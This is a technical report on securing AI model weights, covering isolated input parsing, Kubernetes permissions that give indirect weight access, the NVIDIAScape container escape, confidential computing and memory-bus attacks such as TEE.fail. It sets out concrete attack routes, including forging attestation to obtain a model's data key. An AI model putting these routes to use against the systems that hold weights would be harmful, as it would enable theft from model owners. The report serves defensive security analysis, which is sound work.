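Output formats are harder to keep off the model server because the rules have to apply while the model is choosing tokens. Sending a compiled grammar would give the server another complex object to parse. The front end could instead keep the grammar and send one bit per possible token to mark whether it may come next. This takes about 19 kilobytes for each output token and is easy to check. But it would also add a network exchange for each token, and a slow front end could delay other customers' requests in the same batch. An owner might accept that for a very sensitive model, or offer only a few approved formats and compile them in advance.

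The flaw that stopped workers suggests that even a list of valid token numbers can trigger a bug. But there is much less code to check than in a server that also contains video decoders, web software and a download tool.

### Safer decoders and sandboxes

Writing the parser in a memory-safe language such as Rust removes some flaws, because ordinary Rust code can't write outside its buffers. Shepherd's developers rewrote major parts of the image preparation in Rust. A complete replacement would also have to cover the underlying decoders, since a safe program can still call an unsafe library. Python is largely memory-safe, but that didn't protect vLLM from the JPEG 2000 flaw. Rust also wouldn't have prevented the hanging grammar compiler or the misdirected downloads, because those were logic errors.

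An easier step is to accept fewer formats. Few customers are likely to need JPEG 2000 frames inside a video, and a server that rejects them before decoding isn't exposed to flaws in the JPEG 2000 decoder.

Sandboxing limits what an attacker can do with the flaws that remain in parsing code. A sandbox is a set of restrictions that the operating system enforces on a process. A decoder only has to read a file and return pixels, so its sandbox can block access to the network, the GPUs and all other files. An attacker who takes over the decoder then needs a second flaw, in the sandbox or the operating system, to reach the weights. This is sensible for a small company that runs everything on one host. For a frontier model, a sandbox on a separate parsing machine would be better, because an attacker who escaped it would still not have direct access to the weights.

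The NEAR AI break-in showed that a trusted execution environment cannot replace these measures if the flawed software runs inside it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that parsing bugs in the protected program could let an attacker run code there or extract confidential memory. They also warn about the programs that look up network addresses and contact the key management service, because an attacker who controls the host can send them malicious replies. They recommend starting from an empty software image and adding only what the program needs, a standard that a complete model server with its media libraries falls far short of.

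### The cost of separation

An extra host adds a network trip, but the delay is small. The 6.3 MB image would take about half a millisecond to cross a 100-gigabit link, and 32 video frames of the same size would take about 16 milliseconds. A text prompt takes negligible time to transfer.

Shepherd's developers compared ordinary web requests with gRPC, a more compact protocol that they use to send tokens, for connecting their gateway to a model server. They tested eight models on H100 GPUs at 1,082 test points. There was no clear difference with one request at a time. With 256 requests at once, the gRPC version produced about 8% more output, and with prompts of 7,800 tokens it gained 12.2%. These are the developers' own figures, and they do not measure the effect of moving a parser to another host, but they suggest that a tokens-only connection need not slow down a busy service. The developers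 say that Google Cloud, Oracle, Alibaba Cloud and Together AI use the gateway in production.

The engineering objection is more serious because every new model may come with its own tokenizer, chat template and image preparation, and the front end has to match them exactly. A small mismatch might not cause an error, but it would give the model input unlike its training data and could make its answers worse. The llm-d developers tried three approaches to tokenizing, and each left gaps. NVIDIA says it is still evaluating whether Dynamo's sidecar for vLLM supports all the features of the in-process version.

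vLLM reduces this problem by using the same parsers in its separate front end as in its standard server. An owner with only a few models has an easier job than an open-source project that supports hundreds, because it can test each tokenizer and image format before release. As with Anthropic's loader, engineers can also update the separated code without touching what runs beside the weights.

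## Can whoever runs the orchestration system obtain the weights?

In most systems, whoever runs the orchestration system can obtain the weights unless the model's owner has taken specific precautions. Running the parsers on a separate host makes it harder for a malicious customer to reach the weights, but the hosts that hold the weights still run whatever programs the orchestrator, a part of the control plane, gives them.

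### The argument

1. Weight holders run the code that the control plane gives them.
2. Code on a weight holder can read the weights, or can request the key to them.
3. Whoever controls the choice of code therefore has indirect weight access.
4. The exception is a system in which something outside the control plane checks the code before it can reach the weights.

The components that hold the weights run the software the control plane gives them. A company with thousands of accelerators has to install software remotely, and the control plane exists to do that.

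Code on a weight holder cannot always read the weights, because the operating system can prevent a program with few privileges from reading the model server's memory. But the control plane usually sets each program's privileges too, and it can replace the model server itself, which must have access to the weights.

This conclusion covers only access to the weights. A limit on outgoing traffic could still stop someone from stealing them, provided that the orchestration system's control plane doesn't also set that limit.

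The exception causes most of the practical difficulty. A check is of little use if the control plane can switch it off. The check also has to cover everything the control plane can change about a program, including its settings and attached disks.

### What Kubernetes permissions allow

Many AI companies, including OpenAI, use Kubernetes, an open-source orchestrator that manages a cluster of machines called nodes. Programs run in containers, which bundle a program with its files and separate it from other programs. Ordinary containers on the same node still share one operating system kernel. Kubernetes starts containers in small groups called pods.

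To run a model server, an engineer sends the control plane a specification that lists the container image (the packaged program), the number of GPUs and the disks to attach. A scheduler picks a node, and the kubelet, an agent on that node, starts the pod. Namespaces divide the cluster's contents into groups, and access rules determine what each person or program may do in each one.

The middle column of the table below mostly follows Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices*. The routes to the weights are inferences that assume a cluster without confidential computing.

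| Permission | What it allows | Possible route to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Create pods in a namespace | Running programs with the namespace's secrets, disks and service accounts (identities for programs) | Start a pod that attaches the weight files or requests the key |
| Open a shell in a pod | Running commands in a container | Read the model server's files |
| Read or list secrets | Seeing stored passwords and keys | Log in to weight storage from elsewhere |
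| Create persistent volumes | Attaching folders from the node's own disk (host paths) | Read cached weights or other containers' data |
| Change admission webhooks | Reading new specifications and, with some webhooks, rewriting them | Replace the image of the next model server |
| Change a namespace's labels | Relaxing its security policy in some clusters | Permit pods with control over the node |
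| Administer a node | Full control of its operating system | Read the memory of any program on it |

Permission to create pods can be enough to obtain the weights, but an owner could easily underestimate it because engineers need it for ordinary work. An engineer who may create pods in the namespace where the model servers run can specify a pod that runs a small program, attaches the disk containing the weights, and uses the model server's service account. If the files are in plaintext, the program can read them. If they are encrypted and the KMS checks only the service account, the program can get the key from the KMS. Neither case requires a flaw in Kubernetes, whose developers advise users to consider boundaries within a namespace weak.

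It helps to give the model servers their own namespace, where only an automated deployment system may create pods. That system then has indirect access to the weights, but it is easier to guard than fifty engineers' accounts.

An audit also has to consider permissions that an account could acquire. Some Kubernetes users can impersonate others, issue login tokens for service accounts, or assign roles with more rights than they have. Members of the built-in group "system:masters" bypass every access rule, and an administrator can't revoke this access by removing their roles.

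### Monitoring agents and other helpers

A monitoring agent collects readings such as memory use from every node. Operators commonly gave these agents a permission called nodes/proxy, which also covers running commands in any container on a node. In early 2026, the security researcher Helton reported that even the "get" form of this permission, which looks read-only, was enough to run commands. He found the permission in 69 publicly listed installation packages. These included packages for the monitoring tools Prometheus, Datadog and Grafana, according to OpenFaaS, whose own product was affected when installed with cluster-wide rights.

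The Kubernetes project closed Helton's report as intended behaviour. It now warns in its guide that the permission is not read-only, and that commands run this way bypass the audit log and the admission rules. In April, Kubernetes (2026) announced that narrower permissions for monitoring had become a permanent part of version 1.36. But old grants still work, so an upgrade alone doesn't remove the risk. An intruder who took over an agent with such a grant and had network access to the kubelets could run commands inside the model servers.

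An autoscaler adds and removes copies of a program as demand changes. It should only need permission to change the number of copies, but an autoscaler that can edit the whole specification can also change the image those copies run. OpenFaaS used the nodes/proxy permission for both autoscaling and monitoring. Even a well-restricted autoscaler can spread the weights to more hosts and cause new requests for the key.

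The image registry stores the packaged programs. If a specification identifies an image by a label such as "latest", whoever controls the registry can attach that label to a different image, and a new pod may run it. Identifying the image by its hash prevents this substitution.

Nvidia's GPU Operator installs and manages the software that GPUs need on each node. Nvidia's list of components for ordinary nodes includes a driver manager and the toolkit that connects containers to GPUs. Its list for confidential nodes includes a program that switches the GPUs into confidential mode. Drivers run with very high privileges, so whoever controls the GPU Operator can probably run code with full control of ordinary GPU hosts. On confidential hosts, the KMS has to check the GPU's mode through attestation instead of relying on the GPU Operator to have set it.

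### A container escape on shared GPU hosts

A person who can run a container but not administer its node still has to escape the container. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, CVE-2025-23266, disclosed in July 2025, that let a malicious container take full control of its host. The flaw affected many GPU hosts, and exploiting it took only an image with a three-line build file.

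The toolkit prepares each new container by running a small helper program on the host with high privileges. This helper accepted environment variables from the container's image, including a standard Linux variable that tells a program to load an extra code library. The helper also started with the container's files as its working folder, so a malicious image could supply both the variable and the library. The helper would then run the attacker's code on the host.

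The danger was greatest in cloud services where customers run their own containers on shared GPU hosts, because a malicious customer could have reached other customers' data and models. On a private cluster, an attacker could have tampered with the image repository or persuaded a developer to run a malicious image. The host didn't have to be reachable from the internet.

Wiz reported the flaw to Nvidia at the Pwn2Own Berlin hacking contest in May 2025, and Nvidia published its security bulletin on 15 July. The flaw's severity score was 9.0 out of 10. MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025) includes an 18 July assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that listed no known exploitation. Wiz had published the details only the day before, so this is weak evidence about later attacks.

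Wiz had disclosed a similar escape in the toolkit the previous year. Another serious flaw followed in July 2026, in which an attacker exploits the short gap between the toolkit checking something and using it. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) rates the flaw 8.5 and lists code execution and higher privileges among the possible results. It does not call the flaw a container escape, but the severity details in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) indicate that the damage can extend beyond the toolkit's security boundary. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* records the fix in version 1.19.1.

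Wiz concludes that containers are not a strong security barrier and recommends at least one stronger layer, such as virtual machines, between tenants. The company sells cloud security products, but three serious flaws in the same component in about two years support its advice. It also matters which containers the scheduler places together, because an escape exposes only the weights on the hostile container's host. An owner can reserve certain hosts for model servers only.

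### Where NIST places management

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), NIST's draft SP 800-239, divides an AI data centre into four zones. The last column of the table below applies this section's argument to those zones.

| Zone | Main functions | Relation to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Gateway, data transfer, entry point for users and administrators | No weights needed |
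| Computing | Training and inference on accelerators | Plaintext weights |
| Data storage | Datasets, databases and model files | Encrypted or plaintext weights |
| Management | Monitoring, logging, compliance and system administration | Indirect weight access |

The draft builds on an earlier NIST model for supercomputers, whose management zone configures the computing nodes, manages identities and runs job schedulers. Guo and Tomlinson write that the management zone of an AI data centre works similarly but has more responsibility for monitoring and compliance. However, they discuss Kubernetes when describing the computing zone's software, so it is not entirely clear which zone contains the orchestrator.

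For protecting weights, the orchestrator belongs in the management zone, which needs defences at least as strong as those of the computing zone. Administrators enter through the access zone, which also handles requests from the public. An owner of a valuable model could give administrators a separate entrance so that an attacker who breaks into the gateway isn't on the path of their logins.

Guo and Tomlinson also describe baseboard management controllers, small processors on each server's motherboard. Administrators use them to restart machines, update firmware and control how they boot. The controllers connect to the management zone over a separate network and work independently of the server's operating system. Researchers have found ways to take over the controllers remotely and to move from them to the server itself.

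The draft counts AI agents among potential insiders because they can act on their own. By the argument above, an agent with permission to deploy software to model servers has indirect access to the weights, just like an engineer with the same permission.

### Checks on the orchestrator

With image signing, a cluster can reject images that the approved build system did not sign. Kubernetes clusters can enforce this with an admission webhook, but anyone who can change the webhooks can remove the check. Software on the node can check signatures instead, although a node administrator could disable it. The signature also doesn't cover the settings or disks that the orchestrator adds when it starts the program.

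**Multi-party approval** requires a second person to agree before new code reaches the weight holders. Guo and Tomlinson recommend a technical mechanism that requires human approval for critical actions, for example to prevent someone from putting the wrong model into production. The same mechanism makes it harder for one bribed engineer, or someone with one stolen login, to replace a model server. It fails if a single administrator can bypass it, or if the second person approves changes without reading them.

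With attested key release, the KMS checks a machine's attestation before releasing the key to the weights. The KMS needs administrators who don't also run the cluster, because anyone who can edit the key's policy can remove the attestation requirement. The measurement must also cover the pods that run on a Kubernetes node. If it records only how the node booted, the orchestrator can start a malicious pod afterwards without changing the measurement.

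**Hosts with no shell** have no remote login, so administrators can't browse files or memory in the usual way. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite Amazon's Nitro System, which AWS designed to prevent access by its own operators. AWS commits to this in its service terms, and NCC Group, a security company, has reviewed the design. But Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that a control plane can typically still shut down, duplicate or reconfigure these machines. On a Kubernetes node, the orchestrator could also start a new container that includes a shell.

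### Confidential containers

Confidential Containers, an open-source project, treats the orchestrator as a possible attacker. Red Hat's *Introduction to attestation* explains that the project's threat model covers the infrastructure provider and all the provider's software, including the Kubernetes control plane. Each pod runs in its own confidential virtual machine.

Ylinen and Feldman-Fizthum (2024), in *Confidential Containers Self-assessment*, describe the main parts of the design. With encrypted weights, a typical start would go as follows:

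1. The model's owner writes a policy that specifies what may run in the pod and which requests from the host are acceptable.
2. The orchestrator picks a node, and the host starts the confidential virtual machine.
3. The virtual machine attests to its software and the policy, and a key broker checks the evidence before releasing any keys.
4. The virtual machine downloads the container image itself, so the host never handles the unpacked program.
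5. The model server decrypts the weights inside the virtual machine.
6. An agent in the virtual machine compares each later request from the host with the policy and refuses any that break it.

If the policy forbids shells, an administrator who tries to open one in the pod is refused. Changing the policy would change the attestation, so the key broker would not release the keys. The argument's exception applies here because the owner, not the control plane, controls the check.

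The orchestrator can still help with deployment in this arrangement. CNCF's *Automating Confidential Containers CoCo infrastructure with Kyverno* (2026) describes using Kyverno, a tool that automates Kubernetes configuration, to make deployment easier. Kyverno runs in the untrusted control plane, which is acceptable because the application's owner uses attestation to verify the images and the pod specification, whichever tool prepared them.

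Nvidia has released a version for its GPUs, which its *Release Notes* describe as generally available. All the GPUs on a host must be in confidential mode, and a virtual machine that uses more than one must have all of the host's GPUs. This suits a large model that fills a host anyway, but makes it harder for small models to share one.

NVIDIA claims in its promotional material that the design never exposes the model to the host in plaintext, but notes in its technical documentation that environment variables and configuration files from the orchestrator can be manipulated unless the owner delivers them as sealed secrets, which only the virtual machine can open. For example, a model server might have a setting for where it writes diagnostic files. If an orchestrator could point that setting at a disk it controls, a memory dump written there might contain weights. Edgeless Systems' *Security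 overview* claims that policies and attestation in the company's product detect changes made to runtime settings through the control plane. The protection therefore depends heavily on how much the owner's policy covers.

An attacker could still get in through a flaw in the model server, as in the NEAR AI break-in. Ylinen and Feldman-Fizthum also stress that their assessment is the project's own, not an independent audit.

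### What the orchestrator keeps

| Countermeasure | What it prevents | What the orchestrator can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Signed images | Running unsigned code | Choose among signed images, including old ones, and change their settings |
| Multi-party approval | One person deploying code alone | Deploy whatever the approvers accept |
| Attested key release | Giving the key to a machine whose measurements differ | Change anything the measurement doesn't cover |
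| Hosts with no shell | Administrators logging in | Restart, duplicate or reconfigure machines and start programs |
| Confidential containers | Opening the pod or replacing its contents from outside | Delay or stop the pod and alter settings the policy leaves open |

None of these measures takes away the operator's control over availability. Ylinen and Feldman-Fizthum note that the host schedules the virtual machine and can simply not run it. An attacker could use this to shut down the service, but that wouldn't reveal the weights.

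The orchestrator also keeps control over where programs run, which is more of a concern. It could put an attacker's program on the same processor as the model server, which some attacks on TEEs require. Dedicated hosts reduce this risk only if the orchestrator can't override the reservation, or if the owner can detect that it has.

The orchestrator also has access to metadata such as the number of model copies, their locations, and when each one restarts. A competitor could use this to estimate demand or notice a coming launch, and a thief could use it to choose which host to attack.

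### Who builds the approved code?

Even if the orchestrator cannot replace the approved code, that code can itself be malicious. Engineers review source code, and a build system turns it into the binary that machines run. An attacker who controls the build system can, before it signs the binary or records its hash, add a few lines that copy the weights. The signature and the attestation will both be genuine, so the KMS will release the key.

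Pattern Labs and Anthropic call the build environment an "extremely fruitful target" for this reason. Even without an attacker, when one party builds the program, the others have little assurance that the binary matches the source code. For example, the model's owner can't be sure that it does if the cloud operator builds the program. The paper gives three ways to check.

A reproducible build always turns the same source code into the same binary. One party builds the program and publishes the result, and the others rebuild it and compare. Compiling the program, assembling the container image, and packaging that image for the TEE must all be reproducible, because a single timestamp that differs between builds would change the final hash. Bazel, an open-source build tool, can produce reproducible images for Google's confidential computing service.

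If the build isn't reproducible, specialists can analyse the binary with tools such as BinDiff and compare it with the source code, but this is slower and less certain. Compilers rearrange code to make it faster, so even a binary that hasn't been tampered with may look very different from its source, and an attacker may need to change only one safety check.

The parties can also use a binary that an outside organisation or open-source project has already built and checked by one of these methods. This saves work, but they have to trust the outsider's checks. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that assurances from an open-source community must be legitimate and verifiable.

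Reproducible builds give the strongest evidence of the three, but they show only that the binary matches its inputs. Guo and Tomlinson cite a December 2022 supply-chain attack on PyTorch through a malicious dependency called torchtriton. Two honest builders who both included that package could have produced identical malicious programs, as could two builders who both used a compromised compiler. Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention a 2016 demonstration in which enclave build tools were downloaded from the vendor's website over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have inserted malware.

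A reproducible build is realistic for a small program such as Anthropic's loader. It is much harder for a complete model server, partly because the server usually includes closed-source GPU libraries that only the chip maker can build. An owner could have two teams build the loader on separate machines with different administrators, and let the KMS accept a hash only when both teams report it. An attacker would then have to compromise both builds, or find a weakness in the source code or tools that both builds share.

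## What does confidential computing take out of the boundary, and what does it leave in?

Attested key release and confidential containers both rely on confidential computing, a hardware technology meant to keep the weights hidden from whoever runs the machine. It removes the host's administrators and most of the host's software from the trusted computing base, but the model's owner must still trust the chip makers and all the code inside the trusted execution environment (TEE).

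### How the processor and the GPU work together

An Nvidia GPU in confidential mode works only alongside a confidential virtual machine on the host's main processor. Intel processors support these machines through TDX, and AMD processors through SEV-SNP. The processor creates a temporary key for each confidential machine and uses it to encrypt the machine's data on its way to the memory chips. The hypervisor, which runs and separates the virtual machines on a host, gets only ciphertext if it reads that memory.

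The GPU sets aside a protected region of its own memory, and a firewall on its PCIe connection blocks the host from that region and from most of the GPU's control registers. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* tested the firewall by reading the whole register space of an H100 from the host. In ordinary mode, 7.94% of the fields returned nonzero values, compared with 0.02% (1,042 fields) in confidential mode. Nvidia has not published what most of its registers do, so outsiders can't tell whether it is safe to leave these fields readable.

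The two sides connect as follows:

1. The GPU starts up and checks Nvidia's signature on its firmware.
2. The GPU and its driver in the virtual machine agree on a shared secret. On an H100, they derive 44 keys from it for different kinds of traffic.
3. The GPU signs an attestation of its firmware and configuration. The signing key comes from a secret that Nvidia fused into the chip, mixed with measurements of the firmware.
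4. A verifier in the virtual machine checks that the GPU's certificates lead back to Nvidia, asks an Nvidia service whether any have been revoked, and compares the measurements with values that Nvidia publishes.
5. If everything matches, the user can switch the GPU to its ready state.

The processor attests separately to the virtual machine, so the KMS has to check both attestations.

To load the weights, the virtual machine encrypts them a piece at a time and puts each piece in a staging buffer, an area of memory that the host can read. The GPU copies each piece, checks that nobody has altered it, and decrypts it into the protected region.

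The researchers found several weaknesses around this process. The headers of some commands to the GPU are in plaintext, so the host can follow the commands' progress and possibly repeat, reorder or drop them. The time a transfer takes can reveal its size. The host can also tamper with the signals that report when the GPU has finished erasing memory. None of these weaknesses exposes the weights directly. But the researchers rated the security of the path that carries the weights as unknown, because it runs through Nvidia's closed-source CUDA software and they could not fully inspect it.

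### Native and attached accelerators

Two of the three loading methods in section 3, single-TEE and two-TEE, need an accelerator with native support for confidential computing. Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain that such an accelerator isolates its own memory, attests to its state, and turns off debugging tools and performance counters while it works. With a single TEE, the trusted computing base for the weights includes no software on the main processor. Nvidia's system needs two TEEs, so the virtual machine's software remains in the trusted computing base.

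The bridged method attaches an ordinary accelerator to a TEE on the main processor. Hardware features can restrict access to the accelerator, for example by allowing only the TEE's processor cores to communicate with it. A simpler option is to treat the whole virtual machine as the TEE, with the accelerator as one of its devices, but this adds an operating system and its services to the trusted computing base. In both versions, someone with a probe on the PCIe connection could copy the unencrypted weights.

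### What the owner still has to trust

The table assumes the two-TEE arrangement, with encrypted weights and attested key release.

| Component or party | In the trusted computing base for the weights? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Hypervisor and host operating system | No | They can read only ciphertext |
| Host administrators working remotely | No | They have no more access than the host's software |
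| Storage and network | No | They carry only ciphertext |
| Other tenants | No | An escape to the host does not reach the protected memory |
| Makers of the processor and GPU | Yes | They design the chips and certify the attestation keys |
| Firmware on both chips | Yes | It sets up the isolation and measures the software |
| Everything in the virtual machine | Yes | It runs beside the plaintext weights |
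| KMS and build system | Yes | They release the key and produce the approved code |

Confidential computing is most valuable for taking other tenants and the hypervisor out of the trust boundary. A container escape like the one Wiz found in Nvidia's toolkit would let an attacker control the host but not read the memory of a confidential virtual machine running on it.

The chip makers are the hardest to remove from the trust boundary. Anyone with their signing keys could make a fake machine look genuine, and Gloria Z (2026) points out in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that this would not require a real chip. She considers the difficulty of auditing hardware the biggest problem with TEEs. Projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra publish designs for security chips that outsiders can inspect, but a buyer still can't easily check that a factory followed the design.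 An owner who combines an Intel processor with an Nvidia GPU has to trust both companies.

The processors' isolation has also failed repeatedly. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* cites a dozen studies from 2022 to 2026 that found security flaws in SEV-SNP or TDX. A timeline by Unmitigated Risk includes CacheWarp (2023), the first software-only attack to defeat SEV-SNP's protection against tampering, and HyperTheft (2024), which extracted model weights by observing changes in encrypted data. In February 2025, Google disclosed that AMD processors used a weak hash to check signatures on microcode, the software that controls a processor's basic operations, so an attacker could load a malicious version. Chip makers can fix many such flaws with updates, but an update protects the weights only if the KMS also refuses keys to machines that haven't installed it.

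Unmeasured settings, which section 6 described for containers, are a danger here too. According to Gloria Z, the security company Trail of Bits heavily emphasized them in an audit of WhatsApp's confidential AI service.

### Which accelerators support it

| Accelerator | Confidential mode on the chip? | Links between accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Hopper, such as the H100 | Yes | NVLink unprotected on the H100 |
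| Nvidia Blackwell, such as the B200 | Yes | NVLink encrypted |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 | Yes | Protected across a whole rack |
| AMD Instinct | No, but it can join a confidential virtual machine | Unclear |
| Google TPU | Probably not | Unclear |
| AWS Trainium | No equivalent to Nvidia's | Unclear |

The bottom half of the table relies on *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, an early 2026 survey by the policy blogger elsiejang1, so AMD, Google or AWS may have added features since. AMD's GPUs have no enclave of their own, but an extension called SEV-TIO can bring a GPU into the boundary of a confidential virtual machine over an encrypted, authenticated connection. elsiejang1 applies Pattern Labs and Anthropic's warning about attached accelerators to this arrangement. That seems too harsh, since the warning was mainly about unencrypted transfers, which SEV-TIO prevents. But AMD's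 GPUs still have less built-in protection than Nvidia's.

Sources conflict on whether TPUs support confidential computing. A Google representative told a workshop in October 2025 that they did not yet, but Gloria Z writes that Google's design for private AI mentions TPU enclaves. Google may be using "enclaves" to mean protection around the TPU rather than on the chip. AWS's Nitro Enclaves have historically covered only the main processor.

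According to *Confidential LLM Inference*, H100s have to exchange protected data through the host because NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs, is unprotected on them. Blackwell GPUs avoid this by encrypting NVLink. However, Jain and colleagues note that confidential mode does not encrypt InfiniBand or Ethernet traffic between racks, and that one machine without the mode breaks the protection for the whole deployment. A service that copies experts between racks would therefore have to encrypt the weights itself.

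### The cost in speed

Confidential mode can run with little loss of throughput on recent hardware. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares language models running with and without confidential mode on a single host with B200 GPUs and Intel TDX. The mode reduced throughput by about 1% to 3% with well-configured software, and by 30% to 40% with standard inference software. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which sells this kind of technology, so an independent replication would be useful.

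The gap between those results is large enough to determine whether a company uses the technology. To make up for the loss, the service with 80 copies on 640 accelerators (section 4) would need about 7 to 20 more accelerators if the loss were 1% to 3%, and roughly 270 to 430 more if it were 30% to 40%.

Asad and Grunseid identify two main sources of overhead. Each operation that involves the host adds a fixed overhead, which matters less as the server handles more requests in one batch. Encrypted NVLink traffic adds overhead that depends on how much the GPUs communicate, but the GPU's arithmetic doesn't slow down.

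*The Serialized Bridge* (2026) gives a reason standard software performs badly in confidential mode. Model servers normally save time by overlapping transfers between the processor and the GPU, but there the transfers have to queue for the same protected channel. Engineers may therefore have to remove or restructure features that make an ordinary server faster.

*EnclaveX* (2026) reports tests of Llama 3.1 8B on an H200, a later Hopper GPU, with Intel TDX. The overhead shrank as batches and prompts grew, because the GPU spent more of its time calculating. A busy commercial service should therefore lose less speed than a lightly used one. Jain and colleagues put the added delay at roughly 10% to 20%, but they take that figure from earlier studies, at least one of which used H100s.

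### Plaintext in the accelerator's memory

Jain and colleagues write that confidential mode controls access to HBM but does not encrypt its contents. An attacker who gets around the access controls, for example by probing the hardware, would find the weights in plaintext. *Confidential LLM Inference* agrees about the H100 but states that Blackwell encrypts HBM. Neither paper tested this on Blackwell. Jain and colleagues rely on a study of the H100, and no cloud company offered Blackwell's B100 in confidential mode when *Confidential LLM Inference* appeared in September 2025. Until Nvidia or an independent test settles whether Blackwell encrypts HBM, owners should assume that the weights there are in plaintext.

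CloakLM, Jain and colleagues' weight-shuffling system, is meant to protect weights from attackers who copy this memory. They consider the neighbouring host and the other tenant's GPU (section 4), as well as an attacker with physical access to the server. All three attackers can obtain raw bytes but lack the model server's record of where it put each layer. They hardly need that record on an ordinary server, because PyTorch and vLLM store weights in long unbroken runs and a predictable order.

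CloakLM loads the layers in random order and scatters each layer across memory in two-megabyte pages. It can rearrange the pages periodically while the model is running. It also fills the PCIe connection with harmless traffic to slow down anyone copying data over it.

The tests used Nvidia L40S GPUs, which have no confidential mode. To rebuild a model from a memory dump, Jain and colleagues tried its pieces in different orders until the output matched a known correct answer.

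| Measurement | Ordinary server | With CloakLM |
|---|---|---|
| Address ranges stored in unbroken runs (Llama 3.1 8B) | 91.4% | 2.4% |
| Largest model rebuilt from a memory dump in about 8 hours | 11 GB | Less than 64 MB |
| Accuracy of a small two-way classifier rebuilt from PCIe traffic | About 0.9 | About 0.5, no better than chance |
| Time to copy 48 GB over PCIe | About 45 seconds | Over 8 minutes |

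The extra PCIe traffic added about 1.1 seconds of loading time per gigabyte, but response times did not measurably change once the model had loaded. Jain and colleagues simulated the PCIe attack in software because the real one requires special hardware.

These results provide little evidence of how well the defence would work against an attacker who adapts to it. Every two-megabyte page still contains intact weights, and an attacker could compare pages statistically to work out which belong together instead of trying orders at random. A GPU also usually keeps the map from the model's addresses to physical pages in its own memory, so a complete memory dump might include the map and let the attacker undo the shuffling.

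On a GPU in confidential mode, the firewall and the encrypted PCIe connection should block the two attacks tested in the CloakLM evaluation. That leaves physical probing of HBM, which *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* describes as difficult and likely to destroy the chip. CloakLM is therefore most useful on accelerators that have no confidential mode.

### Attacks on the memory bus

The main processor's memory is easier to reach because it sits on removable modules. In autumn 2025, researchers disclosed three attacks that use an interposer, a small device fitted between a memory module and the motherboard. Battering RAM and WireTap worked on DDR4, an older type of memory. In October, TEE.fail extended the method to DDR5, which current servers use.

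*New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* explains that all three attacks exploit deterministic encryption, in which the processor always turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext. Somebody watching the memory bus can't read the data but can see when a value repeats. By matching repeated values while the processor signs something, an attacker can gradually work out the signing key.

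Chuang, Seto and colleagues (*TEE.fail*, 2026) built their interposer from second-hand parts with tweezers and a simple soldering iron. It cost under $1,000, while an earlier estimate for such equipment was about $170,000. On a fully updated Intel machine, they extracted a key that Intel's attestation depends on, which let them sign false statements about any software. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that one forged attestation passed at Intel's highest trust level even though its measurements were nonsensical. Chuang, Seto and colleagues also extracted signing keys from a confidential virtual machine on a recent AMD processor.

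The attackers presented a genuine attestation from a GPU in another computer as if it came from their own, without breaking Nvidia's GPU or reading its memory. The forged statement about the processor hid the substitution, so they could pass Nvidia's check while running the workload with no protection.

A thief could use the same method to get a model's data key. The thief would extract an attestation key from one Intel server, use it to claim to be running the approved software, attach a borrowed GPU attestation, and ask the KMS for the data key. If the KMS accepts any genuine Intel processor, the thief could buy a server and attack it at home instead of attacking one that belongs to the company hosting the model. The thief would then need only a copy of the encrypted weights.

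Intel and AMD both consider physical attacks on the memory bus out of scope for their products' protections. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't fix the memory encryption of existing processors with a microcode update. AMD plans no mitigation, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Chuang and colleagues do not report a response from Nvidia.

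Since the disclosure, some services that rely on TEEs have started to verify that a machine is in a known cloud data centre or to accept only processors on an approved list. An owner could add the same kind of check to the KMS, so that a key extracted from a processor bought elsewhere would be useless. This wouldn't protect against technicians in the approved data centre, who could attack a processor on the list.

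### Which attackers it stops

Confidential computing works best against people who attack the host remotely, such as a bribed administrator at the operator, an intruder with the administrator's password, or another tenant who has escaped from a container. If the firmware is up to date and the KMS is strict, they all need a new flaw in the TEE to reach the weights.

Confidential computing does little against an attacker who enters through the model server, as the NEAR AI break-in showed. It also doesn't stop the owner's staff who can change the key's policy or the approved code, because attestation confirms only that a machine meets the rules they set.

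Physical access is the main limit on using confidential computing for the most dangerous models. RAND's SL4 requirements include a TEE protected against physical attacks, and elsiejang1 notes that RAND found this protection missing from current GPUs. TEE.fail shows that CPUs lack it too. The model's owner therefore still has to trust whoever controls the building, even if that company's administrators can no longer read the weights remotely.

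## Who must be trusted when the model runs in another company's cloud?

An owner that runs its model in another company's cloud must trust that company with the building and the hardware, because confidential computing offers little protection against physical attacks. How much more the owner must trust the company with depends mainly on who runs the model servers. If the owner runs them, the cloud company's staff would have to get past the isolation around the owner's virtual machines to reach the weights. If the cloud company runs them as its own service, some of its staff choose the code that handles the weights, which gives them indirect access as part of their jobs.

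### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | Who holds the weights? | Who holds the keys? | Who sees prompts? | Who can change the code? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The owner rents machines and runs its own servers | The owner, on the cloud's hardware | The owner, often through the cloud's KMS | The owner | The owner, but the cloud controls the layers underneath |
| The cloud runs the model as its own service | The cloud | The cloud | The cloud | The cloud, starting from software the owner supplies |
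| The cloud resells access to servers the owner runs | The owner | The owner | The owner, and the cloud if requests pass through its gateway | The owner |
| The model runs on the customer's premises | The customer's machines, ideally only inside a TEE | The owner, or a key service that checks attestation | The customer | The owner, but the customer controls the hardware |

The answers about keys are mostly inferences from who runs the servers, because cloud companies write far more about protecting customers' data than about protecting weights. The arrangements can also overlap. A cloud company may resell access to servers that the owner runs on machines rented from it, and the owner must then also trust that company's hardware.

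As of late 2026, the main services compare as follows:

| Service | Who runs the model servers? | Whose data centres? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and OpenAI models on Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS's |
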